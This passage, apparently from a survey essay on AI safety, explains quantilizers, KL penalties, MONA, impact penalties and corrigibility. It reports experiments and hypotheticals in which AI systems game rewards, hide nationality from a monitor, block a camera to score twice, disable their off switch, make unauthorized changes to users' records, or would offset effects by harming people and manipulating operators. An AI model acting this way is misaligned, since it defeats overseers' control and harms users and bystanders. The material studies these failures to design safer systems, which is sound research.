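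The safety guarantee follows in one line. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action *a* does and the utility function overlooks, and suppose that it is never negative. Since $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the system just drew an action from $\gamma$. Taylor's bound for unnatural burritos uses the same reasoning, with the feasible set in place of the top fraction *q*.

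Suppose that one action in a million under $\gamma$ leads to catastrophe. Setting *c* to 1 for those actions and 0 for all others, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes a catastrophe with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{0.01} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If there are a million apples and the rotten one looks the most delicious, someone who always takes the best-looking apple gets the rotten one. Someone who picks at random from the 10,000 best-looking apples has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it. They don't need to know what rot is, just as the designers of a quantilizer don't need to list the possible catastrophes.

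No other rule gives the same guarantee with a higher expected utility. If a system takes some action $a$ with probability greater than $\gamma(a)/q$, all the hidden harm might be in that one action, and the bound would fail. Under this limit, a system gets the highest expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

The bound also covers the action "build a maximizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, so a quantilizer whose base distribution gives this action a very low probability will avoid it. If people would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand. This is progress on reflective stability, but it depends on whose behaviour $\gamma$ describes. The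 bound would be weaker if $\gamma$ described people who work at AI companies, since building powerful optimizers is their job.

### When an adequate plan is one in a trillion

The limit on harmful actions applies to useful ones too. Let *p* be the probability under $\gamma$ of a plan that would carry out the pivotal task, and *r* the probability of a catastrophic plan. Then

$$P_Q(\text{success}) \le \frac{p}{q}, \qquad P_Q(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{r}{q}$$

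People don't normally invent machines that melt every GPU on Earth, so *p* might be something like one in a trillion. That figure is invented, and so is an *r* of one in a million, but together they show the difficulty:

| *q* | Highest possible chance of success | Bound on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1, which rules nothing out |
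| 1 in a trillion | 1 | 1,000,000, which is meaningless for a probability |

The designers can't fix this by choosing a better *q*. A good chance of success requires *q* to be about as small as *p*, which makes the bound on catastrophe about $r/p$. That bound is useful only if catastrophic plans are much rarer under $\gamma$ than adequate ones. A 1% bound would require catastrophes to be rarer than one in 100 trillion. Even Yudkowsky's lenient standard, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, would require them to be rarer than one in two trillion.

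If the bound is meaningless, quantilization no longer gives any reason to expect safety, though the system wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster. The simplest quantilizer would also be impractical, because it would have to draw about a trillion plans from $\gamma$ and evaluate them all to find the best. A more efficient search would have to be powerful, and the designers would need some other reason to trust it.

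Taylor and colleagues considered the base distribution the main difficulty. A random draw from it must be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. The designers might get closer to meeting both requirements by basing $\gamma$ on expert engineers instead of ordinary people. If this raised *p* to one in ten thousand, a 1% bound would require catastrophic plans to be rarer than one in a million, which is at least conceivable. But no expert has carried out such a task, so $\gamma$ would have to come from a model that predicts what experts would do in an unfamiliar situation. If that model's plans went disastrously wrong once in 100,000 draws, the bound would be 10%. Improving $\gamma$ therefore means doing more of the safety work before the quantilizer starts.

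Choosing a neutral distribution doesn't avoid the problem either. If $\gamma$ gives equal probability to each of the roughly 1.1 trillion computer programs up to 39 bits long, a quantilizer with *q* = $2^{-40}$ always runs the highest-scoring program, just as an ordinary maximizer would.

Another reply is to divide the task. A plan with a probability of one in a trillion might consist of six steps that each have a probability of one in a hundred, and the system could quantilize each step with *q* = 0.01. If every harm comes from a single step, the total expected harm is at most 100 times what it is under $\gamma$, instead of a trillion times. But if the harm comes from the combination of all six steps, the factors multiply and the bound is again $100^6$, or a trillion.

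Individually safe steps can still combine to cause harm. Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and $\gamma$ gives each choice a probability of one half. Each trade looks ordinary, but a million of them could encode a hostile AI, which another computer records and runs. Dividing the task therefore helps most when people can check how the steps fit together, which they may not be able to do for a pivotal act.

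Another objection, from Arbital, is that if good long-run futures are currently very improbable, a quantilizer that avoids improbable outcomes would seem to avoid those too. The purpose of a pivotal act is to bring about such a future.

### When quantilization is the right choice

The proof assumes that hidden effects are only harmful, but ordinary actions may also have large hidden benefits through long chains of consequences. Suppose that under $\gamma$ the hidden harms average 1,000 units and the hidden benefits also average 1,000, so they cancel out. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise the average harm to 100,000 units and lose all the benefits.

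Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee, depending on how good or bad hidden effects can be. If the possible harm is unlimited but the possible benefit is limited, quantilization is best. If the benefit is unlimited but the harm is limited, the best strategy is either maximizing or imitating the base distribution, depending on the numbers. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

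*When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the best model of a fully general, autonomous task. Quantilization could still make sense for narrower tasks if doing somewhat better than a human is enough and the human's instructions and demonstrations together contain everything important. The post leaves open whether any pivotal task meets these conditions.

Carey also tested the method in three simulations where the score didn't match what the designer wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three. A car that had to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

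The quantilizers learned from recordings of human players and did better than reinforcement learning in all three simulations. With *q* = 0.01, they did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping robot simulation but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The results are clearer evidence for avoiding strong optimization of a bad score than for quantilization in particular.

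### Penalties for straying from a base policy

The KL penalty on language models that drift from an earlier version is a softer relative of the quantilizer. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier version, the new model $\pi$ learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *U* is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In 2022, Gao and colleagues showed why developers need something like this. When they let a model drift too far in pursuit of an imperfect reward, its performance on the true objective began to fall.

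*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later examined when the penalty is enough. It treats the reward as the sum of true value *V* and an error *X*, and finds that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is "heavy-tailed", meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can get an enormous reward with almost no drift and be no more useful than before.

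Suppose, for example, that the earlier model produces an answer with an error of at least *t* points with probability $1/t^2$, so an error of at least a million points occurs once in a trillion answers. The new model produces such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 10 points to its average reward, but the drift is only about 0.0002 bits because the model's behavior rarely changes. With larger errors, the same gain requires even less drift. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, gaining 10 points would require about 14 bits of drift for any large *t*, and the penalty could work as intended.

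A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can diverge from its base distribution by about 6.6 bits, far more than the model in this example. Yet it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely, whereas the model made a bad answer ten million times as likely. The KL penalty limits only an average, so even a small divergence can include a huge change in the probability of something rare. The limit on each action is the one that matters for a machine that could kill everyone with one action.

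Kwa and colleagues also proved that gradually weakening the penalty makes the model as useful as one likes, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit. They then examined two reward models of the time. The larger one's scores on 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but giving the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have caused about 19 bits of drift for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

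This is reassuring about those models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but, as in the broom example, it wouldn't make the system mild.

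### Rewarding one step at a time

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that uniformly weaker optimization would cost too much performance to be a good safety measure. It prefers to limit how far ahead the training optimizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's first action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so the model can learn a long scheme that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. At each step *i*, in situation $s_i$, the model learns to choose

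$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The model can still follow long plans, but it learns them from what the overseer expects to work, and an action gets no credit for its later results.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

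In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone without a monitor noticing. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and criticized an English applicant with identical finances for having little money left over. The MONA model's decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the nationality.

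The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimized further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score twice, while the fully short-sighted agent didn't.

MONA stops working if the overseer's judgment depends on results. The researchers tried scoring each loan summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and the summaries soon contained hidden clues to nationality again. MONA also doesn't prevent a bad action that earns reward in a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. A model may also have picked up goals elsewhere in its training, and MONA removes only the incentive that comes from the part where it is used.

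The drawback would be greatest for a pivotal task. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They think such systems could still be far better than people at many things. But if a pivotal task needs a plan whose value people can't recognize in advance, MONA doesn't train the system to find it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly catch by monitoring.

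### Whether language models stop at "enough"

Pihlakas and a co-author (2025) tested whether language models are already mild optimizers, as one might hope, since they learn by predicting text and don't obviously maximize anything. They used simple text simulations that run for many steps. In some, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or several quantities near a target, where too much is as bad as too little, or balance several goals that have no upper limit.

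*Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project, reports that models can start sensibly and then switch to continually increasing a single quantity, usually without recovering. It suggests that the models only appear bounded. A later post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, describes these switches as occasional. The tests show that a model can identify the target and still overshoot it in a long run, but they don't establish that it has become a maximizer. A model that was only repeating its last few actions might behave in much the same way. Either would be a serious fault in a system whose task is supposed to end.

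### Mildness as a fallback

Powerful optimization makes any flaw in a design more likely to cause a failure. According to Arbital, mildness is valuable mainly because it might reduce this risk for the other parts of the design. An AGI that only had low impact might search for bizarre ways to reduce its impact from nearly zero to exactly zero, and this search would tend to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. If the AGI were also mild, it would accept a fairly low impact and stop looking. Mildness also needs low impact, because a system that was only mild might find an easy plan that happens to turn whole galaxies into pink cars. Arbital therefore suggests combining mildness with low impact and a small goal that the system can clearly achieve.

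Mildness can only do so much to make a system safer if the system must carry out a pivotal task. The system has to search hard enough to find a plan that people couldn't find, so mildness can remove only the effort beyond that point. Nobody knows how large that excess is, because nobody can yet measure how much effort the task requires or how much the system would otherwise use.

Arbital warns designers against deliberately relying on such fallbacks. They should make each part as sound as they can, fix every flaw they know about, and then add mildness in case they missed something. For example, they should fix a known loophole in their impact measure even if the system seems too mild to look for it.

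## Limiting side effects

A mild optimizer that accepts a fairly low impact and then stops needs a way to measure a plan's impact. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a task AGI that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large ones in general. If its users ask it to fill a cauldron, it looks for a way that changes little else, so it has a reason not to build a legion of brooms even if nobody has told it that floods are bad.

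The hope is that a large effect is easier to define than a bad one. Suppose the designers describe the world as a long list of variables. A few matter a great deal to people, such as whether a city is under water, and most don't matter at all, such as the position of a grain of sand. Telling them apart would require much of the knowledge of human values that a task AGI is supposed to do without. If the designers listed the important variables themselves, the list would fail once the system could affect something they had left out. But a system that disturbs few variables of any kind will avoid most bad changes without having to identify them. Yudkowsky hoped that this idea had a simple core, which a manageable amount of training could teach.

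### Distance from doing nothing

The simplest way to limit side effects is to penalize an action for each variable it affects. This fails because every action affects everything. Even the twitch of a thumb eventually has a minute gravitational effect on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty can't influence which one the system chooses. Training might not reveal this problem, because the penalty works while the system's model of the world is so crude that most of the world seems unaffected by what it does. It stops working when the system learns better physics, and by then the system may be too intelligent for anyone to switch off.

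Arbital therefore considers measuring how much things change. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing (the null action), $\pi_k$ any other policy, and $o$ the outcome. The penalty is then

$$\text{penalty}(\pi_k) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \rVert\,\big]$$

where the double bars stand for the distance between two outcomes. Defining this distance is already hard, because the same measure has to work whether the system thinks in terms of chess moves, atoms or quantum fields. But suppose somebody has managed it, and asks the AGI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible.

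One problem with penalizing side effects is that weather is chaotic and amplifies tiny disturbances, so whatever the AGI does will eventually move nearly every molecule in the atmosphere. The penalty is about the same whether those molecules end up in a breeze or a hurricane, so it gives the AGI little reason to avoid causing a hurricane that would be useful to it. The designers could penalize only foreseeable effects, which would include a deliberate hurricane, but this might permit the AGI to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

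Another problem is offsetting. Curing cancer lowers the death rate below what it would otherwise have been, and the AGI is penalized for that difference. It can reduce the penalty by killing enough other people to bring the death rate back up.

The penalty also gives the AGI a reason to keep the rest of the world from changing. It might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. Or it might quietly build a weather-control system during one task so that its next task disturbs the weather less.

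Stuart Armstrong noticed a further problem. Suppose that two AGIs share a task, each will do all of it if the other stops, and each measures its impact by what would change if it did nothing. Both count their own impact as nearly zero, because the other would take over, but together they may transform the world. A single AGI could create this situation by building a backup during its first task. If the designers tell it to consider how the backup will affect later tasks, it has to plan across tasks, which again gives it a reason to control the weather.

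Finally, the penalty must not grow without limit in unlikely cases. Someone once wrote an impact penalty as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, making the penalty enormous. An AGI with that penalty would spend all its effort reducing already tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

### Whether to define impact or teach it

Christiano doubted that people should define impact by hand. In the comments on *Low impact*, he proposed an agent that avoids changing something if it predicts that a human would call the change a problem. The agent may not be able to learn the concept of "important change", but it can use the simpler concept of "big change" to make its predictions. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner should predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. The agent would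 then be at least as cautious as one with a built-in measure of impact. Christiano also thought that low impact was unlikely to have a clean definition, partly because of the problems Arbital lists.

Yudkowsky replied that an AGI trained on labelled examples might learn an odd version of low impact that would fail the next time it gained new options, much as the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. A planner trying to avoid penalties would tend to find such failures. He thought people could trust the system more if they understood which version it had learned. Later researchers mostly wrote explicit formulas, as he preferred, but tested them on agents far too weak to search for loopholes.

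### A world in which nobody switched it on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where *u* rewards the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on *u* that is fairly easy to reach, so that the AI can't justify a large impact with an even larger gain.

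They compared the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. To give the second world a definite probability, they imagined the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* means that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ that it doesn't. They would describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. If $V_w$ is the list of these facts in world *w*, one possible penalty is

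$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. The AI only needs to estimate how likely they are, so nobody has to measure them.

Using probabilities deals with much of the chaos problem. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a close election to Alice. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so Alice's chances were the same whether or not it made the breakfast, and *R* hardly changes. If the AI steered a hurricane on purpose, the probabilities would change.

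As written, the formula is too lenient. A billion facts can combine in so many ways that each combination is extremely improbable. The AI could move the world from one huge set of combinations to a completely different set, and the largest single difference would still be close to zero. Adding up all the differences would catch this, but then almost any action might look large, because one could usually tell from so many facts together that something had happened.

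Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measuring an AI's impact by how hard its effects are to detect. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, an AI has low impact if an ideal reasoner would need a large share of all the data about the world fifty years later to tell whether anyone had switched it on.

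Choosing $\mu$ is dangerous under any of these measures. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful, but the safe range might be so narrow that a million steps produce nothing and the next produces a catastrophe. There might be no safe range, because people would report and discuss anything an advanced AI visibly did, which could affect economic policy and the development of AI. The AI also calculates *R* with its own probability estimates, so if *R* is carelessly defined, the AI might be able to lower it by changing how it makes those estimates.

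### Keeping states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that an impact penalty involves two separate choices: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure of how far the world has departed from it. The agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline and *d* is the departure. The researchers built small grid games in which a bad choice leads to visible misbehaviour.

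In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as damage, and an agent with a relative-reachability penalty takes the plate off the belt. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the vase is broken in the baseline, so many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This is a harmless example of the same kind of offsetting as killing people to cancel out the effects of a cancer cure.

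A stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there. To catch delayed harm, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it took the action and then stopped, and compare that with what would happen if it stopped immediately.

The obvious measure of departure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, because neither is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues instead used relative reachability, which averages the loss over every state *s* in the set of possible states *S*:

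$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x; y)$ is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same state, falls as the journey from *x* to *y* gets longer, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. In a third game, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. This makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is high. Agents with this measure took a slightly longer route.

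The formula needs the distance between every pair of states, which a computer can work out for a small grid but not for a city. The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with goals. Someone who breaks expensive equipment in a factory makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct one that the designers failed to write down. So if the agent preserves its ability to achieve various other goals, it may preserve its ability to achieve the right one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and let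 $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent is considering whether to shove a box into a corner:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value after doing nothing | 5 | 3 |
| Value after shoving the box | 1 | 3 |
| Absolute change | 4 | 0 |

The unscaled penalty is 4. Because the units of such goals are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value after doing nothing, here 8, to get 0.5. They then multiply by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the reward. With their usual $\lambda$ of 0.67, an action that earns 1 point and shoves the box scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.67. An action that earns the same point but lowers goal 1 only from 5 to 4 scores about 0.92, so the agent prefers it.

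The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so if the shove had raised goal 1 from 5 to 9, the penalty would also have been 4. Counting gains matters when the operators want to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more of almost every goal than one that accepts shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would permit this. In the experiments, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not. The latter also passed the other four tests, which involved a crate, a pedestrian, a vase and a moving pallet. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and about five were enough to protect the crate.

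The gridworlds had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

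Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Their agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers separately scored how much it disturbed fragile green patterns, which its reward ignored. The main tests used a single auxiliary goal. A random goal defined on the agent's full view of the grid would have taken far too much experience to learn, so the researchers first trained a neural network to compress that view into one number. The agent then had to preserve its ability to obtain high values of that number, which nobody had designed to relate to green cells.

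| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, with few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells, with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The result on the last task is the most impressive, because a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting grid usually left the agent with no reward. But in two of the static tasks, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than Turner's. The researchers couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds. A high enough $\lambda$ made the agent stop moving.

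The green patterns were also close to the agent, so destroying them probably affected what it could do next. Turner and colleagues noted that more distant effects might not change the values of the agent's auxiliary goals. A powerful machine could poison people on another continent without making any of its own goals harder to achieve.

### Where size and harm come apart

An AI penalized for the size of its side effects may choose the more harmful action, although measuring size instead of harm was supposed to make the problem easier. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, while another produces a lot of oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less. Adjusting the weight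 of the penalty doesn't help, since the AI closes the plant if the weight is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if it is low. An AI that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would also be penalized.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. People want the agent to offset this effect by closing the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing it. A baseline in which the agent never acts does reward closing the door, but it also rewards putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

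Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to tell the two cases apart. The agent could undo the effects of steps it took toward its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of the goal itself. If it had cured cancer, for example, it could not then cause the survivors to die. They have worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal state.

### Side effects of language-model agents

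Developers now give language models access to email, calendars and other shared records, where a model can do what its user asked but also make changes the user didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks for measuring this. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorized, and a program compares them with the changes the model made. For example, a model asked to cancel one meeting in a series shouldn't cancel the whole series.

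Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, and about half of these runs affected someone outside the workspace. Even among runs counted as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests. If Alice had sent two emails with the same subject and the user asked the model to forward "the" email, the model was supposed to ask which one, but in 38.8% of such cases the models made a change without asking. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% included an unauthorized change. The rate across all runs ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models had similar success rates. In three models, instructions to confirm changes before making them reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

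This benchmark doesn't measure impact in Arbital's sense. It counts even a tiny change, such as an extra comment on an internal ticket, as a violation, but would allow an enormous one if the user had authorized it. The benchmark relies on a list of permitted changes, which somebody had to write for every task. Even in office work, the right list isn't always obvious. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no clear majority on others.

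Overman and Bayati (2026) also applied the older kind of penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their penalty used ratings from smaller models in place of Turner's auxiliary goals. It roughly halved an agent's ethical violations in a text adventure and modestly reduced its reward.

### An act chosen for its effects

Low impact conflicts with the purpose MIRI's writers had in mind. A pivotal act has to make a large difference a billion years later, so its impact is enormous by any measure that counts effects far enough into the future. Arbital gives the example of a low-impact AGI whose task is part of a plan to stop another AI from turning everything into paperclips. If the plan works, it saves many galaxies that would otherwise become paperclips.

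The penalty gives this AGI a reason to choose a method that probably won't work, since failure changes the world less. It might also complete the task and then restore the original danger, for instance by building devices that create hostile AIs at random.

Alternatively, the intended effect may be so large that nothing else registers. Suppose that success earns 1 point, that the intended effects measure 1,000,000 units and that poisoning a city measures 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) The AGI will act only if the weight $\lambda$ satisfies

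$$1 - \lambda \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 0$$

so $\lambda$ has to be below one in a million. At half that value, success is worth 0.5 points after the penalty, and poisoning the city costs 0.0005. The AGI would therefore poison the city if this raised its chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the task were to make a burrito, with intended effects of only 1 unit, the designers could set $\lambda$ at 0.5, and poisoning the city would cost 500 points.

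The measure must therefore exempt the effects that people want. The simplest rule, exempting everything that follows from the completed task, would also exempt terrible effects. If an AGI paints a car pink, the owner's gasp follows from the completed task. If the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines that go on to eat bystanders, those deaths follow from it too. People accept the first consequence and not the second because one is harmless and the other is terrible. If the measure has to distinguish effects on that basis, the designers are back to defining "bad".

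Arbital considers a neutral rule, under which the AGI might exempt whatever effects are typical of the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and only a few destroy the world. But nobody has worked out how to count the "ways". The rule also seems wrong for shutting down a nuclear power plant, because people would want the AGI to release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount. The causal diagram has a similar weakness. If the shutdown itself releases radioactivity, the release is a consequence of the goal, and the AGI would have to leave it alone.

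A pivotal act makes the line even harder to draw. There is no typical way to melt every GPU on Earth. The operators would want the melting to stop dangerous AI projects, but might not want it to disable hospital equipment that used the same chips. The same event causes both effects, so the AGI can't distinguish them without information about the act's purpose. For ordinary tasks, Arbital suggests that the operators might need to permit only a few further effects, such as cured patients feeling better and a larger population using more resources. For a pivotal act, a complete list would have to cover much of what happened in the world afterwards.

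Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to let a low-impact AI have a large intended effect. The easiest is to exempt the content of its messages from the impact penalty. The penalty still blocks every other route by which the AI might influence the world, but it doesn't make the messages safe. When a message contains a design for a nanomachine, most of the danger comes from that design.

In another proposal, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners later announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The AI must keep the world similar to one in which a random choice happened to win. This is reassuring because a random choice wins one time in a thousand, so such a world isn't especially strange. But if a pivotal act would succeed without the AI only one time in a trillion, a world in which it succeeded might be very strange, and keeping the real world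 similar to that one would guarantee little. Quantilizers have a similar problem with plans that people would almost never think of.

In one of their examples, two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and considers her impact only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her answer changes almost nothing. Bob does the same with the vertical coordinate. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. The method relies on what was a flaw in the backup AGI, that each AI has a low impact only in a world without the other.

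Saving Earth from an asteroid is a huge effect, so low impact doesn't rule out a pivotal act in principle. But the method works only because the AIs output just two numbers and neither can find out that the other is running. If they were robots that walked over to the laser and met, nobody could predict how they would behave. The same would be true of two AGIs that had to release nanomachines around the world.

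A low-impact AGI therefore seems better suited to designing something in a laboratory than to carrying out the decisive act. The impact penalty could discourage it from taking over the laboratory or gathering more computers than it needs. But the penalty couldn't make the design safe to use, because the operators have to exempt the design's effects from it.

### Ranking effects for review

If designers can't separate good effects from bad ones, they may still be able to use an impact measure to flag effects for human review. In Arbital's fallback, the AGI lists the effects of its plan from largest to smallest, and the operators decide which ones to allow. The measure then only has to be good enough that no large effect is missing from the list. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggested that the system ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high.

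How well this works depends on the length of the list. Yudkowsky imagined ten people who can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day without getting careless, for a total of 440 checks. If the catastrophe is the thousandth item, they won't reach it that day. He raised this objection to Christiano's proposal to predict which changes people would object to, but it also applies to a list sorted by size. For a pivotal act, the intended effects and their many consequences would come first, and the operators would have to check all of these before reaching a smaller effect that could still kill a great many people.

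If the AGI expects a penalty for every effect the operators don't approve, it may also have an incentive to persuade them to approve more effects, or to steer them toward tasks that score well. The abort button depends on the same measure of impact, since Yudkowsky defined an abortable plan as one that people can quickly convert into a plan with low impact. Any ranking of effects is also only as good as the AGI's predictions. A single escaped nanomachine is a very small change at first, so it will rank near the top only if the AGI correctly predicts that the machine will copy itself.

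## Keeping the system correctable and its plans stoppable

If an AGI fails to predict that an escaped nanomachine will copy itself, its operators may discover the mistake only partway through the task. They would want to stop the AGI, repair it and perhaps change its goal. People can do this with ordinary software whenever they like. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how they could still do it with a machine intelligent enough to disable its shutdown code or talk its programmers out of shutting it down.

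They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such an agent

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't deceive or manipulate them;
- repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage;
- stays correctable as it changes, and builds other agents only if they are correctable too.

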